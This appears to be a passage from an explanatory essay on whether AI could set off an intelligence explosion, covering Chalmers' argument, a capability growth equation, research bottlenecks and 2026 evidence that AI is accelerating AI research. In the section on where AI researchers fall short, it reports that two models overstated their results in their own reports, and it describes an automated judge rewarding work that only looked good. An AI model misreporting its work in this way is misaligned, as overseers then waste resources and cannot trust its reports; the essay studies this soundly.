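Each step holds only "absent defeaters", meaning if nothing such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest gets in the way. "Before long" may mean centuries and "soon after" may mean decades, so Chalmers is much more cautious about dates than most people who cite his argument. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, writing for IEET, a technology think tank, complained that Chalmers refused in a talk to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published article describes these levels but leaves open what scale they are on, which is a real difficulty because current models have uneven abilities.

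Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to reproduce what it does. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without anyone understanding it, so people who understand something about it should manage at least as well. The premise looks much safer now than it did in 2010, and on some definitions of AGI it has already come true.

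Whether the second premise holds depends on how people build the AI. Parents produce human-level intelligence by having children, but they can't extend that method to produce a child ten times as clever. Copying a brain one cell at a time might have the same limitation. Training a language model doesn't, because companies have repeatedly obtained more capable models by adding computing power and improving their methods.

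The third premise is the most doubtful. Suppose each machine can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. After 50 generations, the latest machine is about 117 times as intelligent as the original. But suppose the gains are 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, halving each time. Every machine still designs a better one, but none is ever more than about 21% more intelligent than the original. So Good's observation that a very clever machine could improve on itself is not enough, because the improvements must also not shrink too quickly. Chalmers recognises this and names several ways the premise could fail. For example, intelligence might have an upper limit, or greater intelligence might bring little extra skill at designing intelligent machines.

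### The growth equation

A simple equation describes the same process without separate generations:

dI/dt = kI^r

I is the capability of the best AI, and dI/dt is the amount by which it grows each year. The number k sets the initial speed. The number r says how strongly capability feeds back into further progress. If I starts at 1 and k is 0.1, capability begins by growing at 10% a year whatever the value of r. After that, the curves separate:

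| Years | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 3.31 | 10 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 | Infinite |
| 20 | 4 | 7.39 | Infinite | – |

At r = 1, the solution is I = e^(0.1t), where t is the number of years. This is exponential growth, like compound interest. At r = 0.5, the solution is I = (1 + 0.05t)². Capability still rises without limit, but its percentage growth rate falls, reaching 5% a year when I = 4. At r = 2, the solution is I = 1/(1 − 0.1t), which grows to infinity as the denominator reaches zero at ten years. This is called hyperbolic growth. For any r above 1, I becomes infinite after 1/(k(r − 1)) years.

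Two opposing effects determine r. More capable AI does more research, which speeds up progress. But researchers find the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more research. Suppose doubling capability doubles the amount of research done. If another 10% gain takes the same amount of research as before, it arrives in half the time, and r is 2. If it takes twice as much research, the two effects cancel out, and r is 1. If it takes four times as much, the gain takes twice as long, and r is 0.

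Nothing physical becomes infinite, so the equation must fail before the critical date. Suppose r is 2, but experiments take so long that capability can't more than double in a year. Growth reaches that limit after about eight and a half years, and after ten years capability is about 19 instead of infinite. Other limits, such as a shortage of electricity, could then slow growth further. *From AGI to ASI*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, predicts that such frictions will bend the curve into an S shape well before any singularity. It also notes that people now use "singularity" for any very fast rise in AI capability, even if it isn't mathematically singular. LessWrong's *Intelligence explosion* describes a surge that continues until it meets physical limits.

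A rise from 1 to 19 in ten years would still be enormous compared with a rise to 2.72. So the existence of limits doesn't settle the practical question of how far capability rises before it meets them. That question is also hard to settle with early data, because after five years the fastest curve in the table is only 28% above the slowest, a difference that measurement errors could easily hide.

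### Harder ideas and bottlenecks

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that sustained growth of this kind is a very strong assumption, partly because good ideas become harder to find. Computer chips are the standard example. Economists estimate that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

This is good evidence that r is lower than it would otherwise be, but it doesn't show that r is below 1. Chipmakers doubled the number about 20 times in that period, so each doubling took only around 15% more research than the one before. If each doubling had also doubled the amount of research, progress would have accelerated rapidly. But people did the research, and faster chips did little to increase the number of researchers. The main question is therefore whether AI can do the research itself.

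Thorstad also argues that bottlenecks will hold progress back, much as they do in the wider economy. In AI research, the bottleneck may be running experiments on a limited number of chips. Estimates of how well more thinking can make up for a shortage of chips range from hardly at all to quite easily.

A further objection is that exponential growth in computing power may bring only linear gains in capability, as it has for performance in several fields. *From AGI to ASI* conservatively estimates that effective computing power for AI is growing tenfold each year. This reflects yearly changes in which a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing, spending rises 2.5-fold, and algorithms come to need a third as much computing. If each tenfold increase adds the same amount of capability, even this growth would produce only steady progress.

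Davidson (2026) separates the feedback into three stages in *Updates from METR report*. More capable AI does more research work, which adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. A weakness at any stage can stop an explosion. If thousands of brilliant AI researchers are waiting for the same chips, the feedback fails at the second stage. If they get the chips but the remaining improvements are tiny, it fails at the third.

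The second stage has a less obvious weakness. Some training methods help little in small experiments but a great deal in large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the invented example of a method that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a much larger one 4 times as efficient. Much of the progress credited to clever research might then come from buying more chips, and would stop if the supply of chips stopped growing. Davidson guesses that the effect is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and the size of their training runs changes little in that time. He asks them to publish the data needed to check this.

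Ho and Whitfill complain more broadly that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise. They recommend experiments in which, for example, a company could give two groups of researchers the same AI but different amounts of computing power, and compare how much each group discovers.

### The one kind of usefulness an explosion needs

An AI has to be useful for AI research to contribute to its own progress. A model that could prove any theorem but couldn't improve a training method would do little to increase r. A system that was very good at finding training methods might start an intelligence explosion even if it couldn't plan a holiday or count the objects in a photograph. Intelligence and usefulness are therefore closely connected by this yardstick, because an AI's capability leads to more capability only if researchers can use what it produces.

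*From AGI to ASI* describes three ways this could happen. AI can write better code and designs for its successors. It can also produce material that later models learn from, such as proofs and worked solutions. AlphaZero, an earlier Google DeepMind system, reached superhuman strength at chess by training on games against itself, without any change to its program. Finally, many AI agents could divide the work among themselves and put the resources they save into further improvement.

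Usefulness outside the laboratory matters too, because it brings in money. A chatbot that helps people with their tax returns does nothing directly for AI research, but its subscribers help pay for the chips that researchers need.

Self-improvement also needs a reliable way to tell whether a new system is better, which *From AGI to ASI* calls the evaluation problem. The automated judge on the Remote Labor Index accepted almost three times as much of GPT-5.5's work as people did. A company that used such a judge to choose between new models would reward work that only looked good, and repeating the process could make this worse. The problem is much smaller in mathematics because a computer can check each step of a proof. An AI could therefore improve very quickly at mathematics while making little progress at tasks that need human judgement.

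### How much AI research AI now does

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies publish how much of their research is done by AI. By Anthropic's own estimate, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The rise is striking, but people were still supervising the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

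The share of research that AI does is also different from how much it speeds research up. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, a project would take 74% of the time, so research would be about 35% faster. If AI did 90%, research would be ten times as fast. Automating the last few tasks that need people can therefore increase speed more than automating all the earlier ones.

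Progress looks more dramatic when measured by the amount of code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the typical engineer at the company was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic accepts that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, on standard economic assumptions, the eightfold increase still implies that coding agents more than double what a researcher gets done.

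Import AI (2026) concludes that AI can already automate coding, a major part of AI research. It cites Claude Mythos Preview's score of 93.9% on SWE-Bench, a benchmark of real software problems that it calls a reliable proxy for coding skill. But in March, METR's *Notes* reported that maintainers of software projects would have rejected roughly half of recent agents' solutions that passed the benchmark's tests. Later models may well do better, and the growth in merged code suggests that engineers find much of it acceptable.

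### Whether progress is speeding up

The best evidence on the size of the effect comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks. Computing power for training had not grown faster than before, so it could not explain the faster pace. The researchers tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration and saw no obvious bottleneck for the next year.

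The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers another explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length before answering. Agents were too weak then to have caused the change. Anthropic's models show a similar jump in late 2025, which might be the same improvement arriving later. This is compatible with METR's view that causes other than AI assistance probably played a larger part in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had also found strong evidence of acceleration on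 three of four measures by April, and attributed it to reasoning models.

Even if METR is right about both the doubling and its cause, that wouldn't show that r is above 1. AI could have doubled k, the basic speed of research, as a better laboratory or a larger staff might. If r were 0.5, progress would be twice as fast for a while, but its percentage growth would still decline. Evidence of an explosion would require the pace to keep rising as the models improve, without faster growth in computing power.

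Davidson is similarly cautious. He thinks METR's findings count against the extreme view that extra research work barely helps without more chips, but they don't rule out a bottleneck that appears only when progress is several times faster than now. The report made him consider an explosion more likely, but he thinks it "could still go either way". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is much more alarmed. He writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Extrapolating is especially risky here because small errors in r can greatly change the predicted date. In the example above, lowering r from 2 to 1.5 moves the critical date from ten years away to 20.

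### What OpenAI's loss curve measures

Another possible sign of acceleration comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/4, its perplexity for that word is 4, as if it were guessing at random among four words. Pretraining loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, about 1.39 in this case, and a lower loss means better predictions. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that pretraining loss is the key to understanding progress in AI. He published OpenAI's results on a fixed set of text from the company's own code.

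*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the results for METR. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Perplexity therefore fell by about 2% a year before the change and 14% a year after it. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and training, would have suggested a slowdown.

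But the steep part of the curve covers less than a year, and gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests an ordinary explanation. OpenAI had apparently struggled for two years to scale up its pretraining. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of human research at once, along with computing power it had been unable to use well. This would cause a sudden burst of progress without any help from AI, but the burst would end once OpenAI had worked through the backlog. Another year of data should help distinguish this explanation from AI self-improvement.

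Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) publishes Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and makes the same point about what it omits.

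The reverse has now happened as well. Loss has broken sharply from its trend, but general capability indexes have not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. A model might predict the next word much better but make poorer use of a long chain of reasoning. If the hypothesis is right, an explosion in one measure of intelligence could coincide with steady progress in another.

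### Where AI researchers fall short

Tests of complete research projects give much less support to the idea of an explosion. In October, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) described a test in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models tested had never seen this method, and they were given thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated these results in their reports. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method and still didn't fully match it.

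One method is a small sample, and human researchers might also do badly if asked to match a particular discovery. The original researchers presumably chose their own question and published because the answer was good. Still, the models' inflated reports are a serious weakness in a researcher. If a company built its next model on such claims, it would waste computing power on methods that didn't work.

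In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues report a similar weakness in two case studies. They gave agents research questions from unpublished work, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had done the original work rejected both results. Most benchmarks of AI research miss this kind of failure because they use narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify.

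These failures are compatible with METR's finding of a large speed-up, because research can go much faster when AI does the coding, even if people still choose the questions and judge the results. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* suggests that AI mainly makes the easiest improvements. It cites an experiment in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let agents tune a training program. The agents found real improvements, mostly small adjustments to existing settings, but were cautious about open-ended ideas. If AI is mainly making easy improvements, progress will speed up until they run out and then slow down.

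The model also cites Terence Tao's earlier remark that AI was good at "knocking off the easiest" mathematical problems. AI has since solved some of the hardest ones, so a weakness at hard research problems may not last either. But a proof has a definite standard of success, while part of the skill in AI research is noticing which experiments are worth running.

On balance, the evidence from 2026 strongly suggests that AI is speeding up AI research, but it doesn't yet show that the feedback is strong enough to sustain an intelligence explosion.

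### A rate or an event, not a level

A test score describes how capable a system is now, while a singularity describes how fast capability is changing, or a moment when the change becomes extreme. The two measures can rank systems differently. Suppose one company's AI has a capability of 10 and improves by 5% a year, while another's has a capability of 1 and improves by 50%. The second company is much closer to a singularity, but the first will have the better AI for the next six years, and its AI is the better choice for anyone who needs a diagnosis today.

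The rate of progress also depends on the scale. If capability doubles every year, a graph of it curves steeply upwards but a graph of its logarithm is a straight line, and neither graph is more correct than the other. The units of the Epoch Capabilities Index are arbitrary, so a straight line on it doesn't show that intelligence is growing steadily, and an accelerating line doesn't by itself show that r is above 1. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure at the time when measuring them matters most.

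An intelligence explosion could also begin well before it showed in economic data. Companies use their best models internally before releasing them, and Mowshowitz notes that the acceleration at Anthropic is clearer when the data include its unreleased models. Customers then need time to reorganise their work, and shortages of physical inputs may limit what they gain. National output could still be growing at 2% a year while AI models in a laboratory were improving faster every month, so someone who looked only for Nordhaus's economic singularity would miss the intelligence explosion that Good described.

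An economic singularity could also happen without an intelligence explosion if billions of copies of a model no smarter than today's had enough robots.

*From AGI to ASI* treats improvements in capability and reductions in cost as different routes to a changed world. It places machines on a continuum based on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, with AGI at about the level of the median person and artificial superintelligence (ASI) far above it. As a rough standard, an ASI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years. It should also complete that decade of a whole research field's work in perhaps a year.

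The paper also considers what would happen if capability stopped improving but the cost of running a given AI kept falling by a factor of four each year. Work that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $1,000 in ten years. Almost anyone could then afford the kind of effort that recently produced major mathematical proofs. The paper calls this "Cognitive Industrialization", which could transform many jobs without making any machine more intelligent.

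Compressing research into less time also does not by itself compress economic growth. An economy that fitted ten years of 2% growth into one year would grow by 22%. It would have to finish the research, build the factories, train the staff and sell the products, all within that year. *From AGI to ASI* suggests that a series of large changes may be more likely than a single one. If so, waiting for the singularity would be a poor way to follow progress, because much of the change could happen without any single event that could be called a singularity.

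The absence of an intelligence explosion would not show that AI is unintelligent. Humans are intelligent, but nobody has redesigned their own brain to become cleverer and then used the improved brain to do it again. An AI might similarly be brilliant at mathematics and medicine even if improving AI further became too difficult or too expensive. People might also decide to prevent an explosion. Pachocki has proposed that companies agree on capability limits and stay within them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but warns that a limit on pretraining loss alone would leave reinforcement learning unrestricted. If companies agreed to slow down, the pace of progress would reflect their agreement as well as the abilities of their models.
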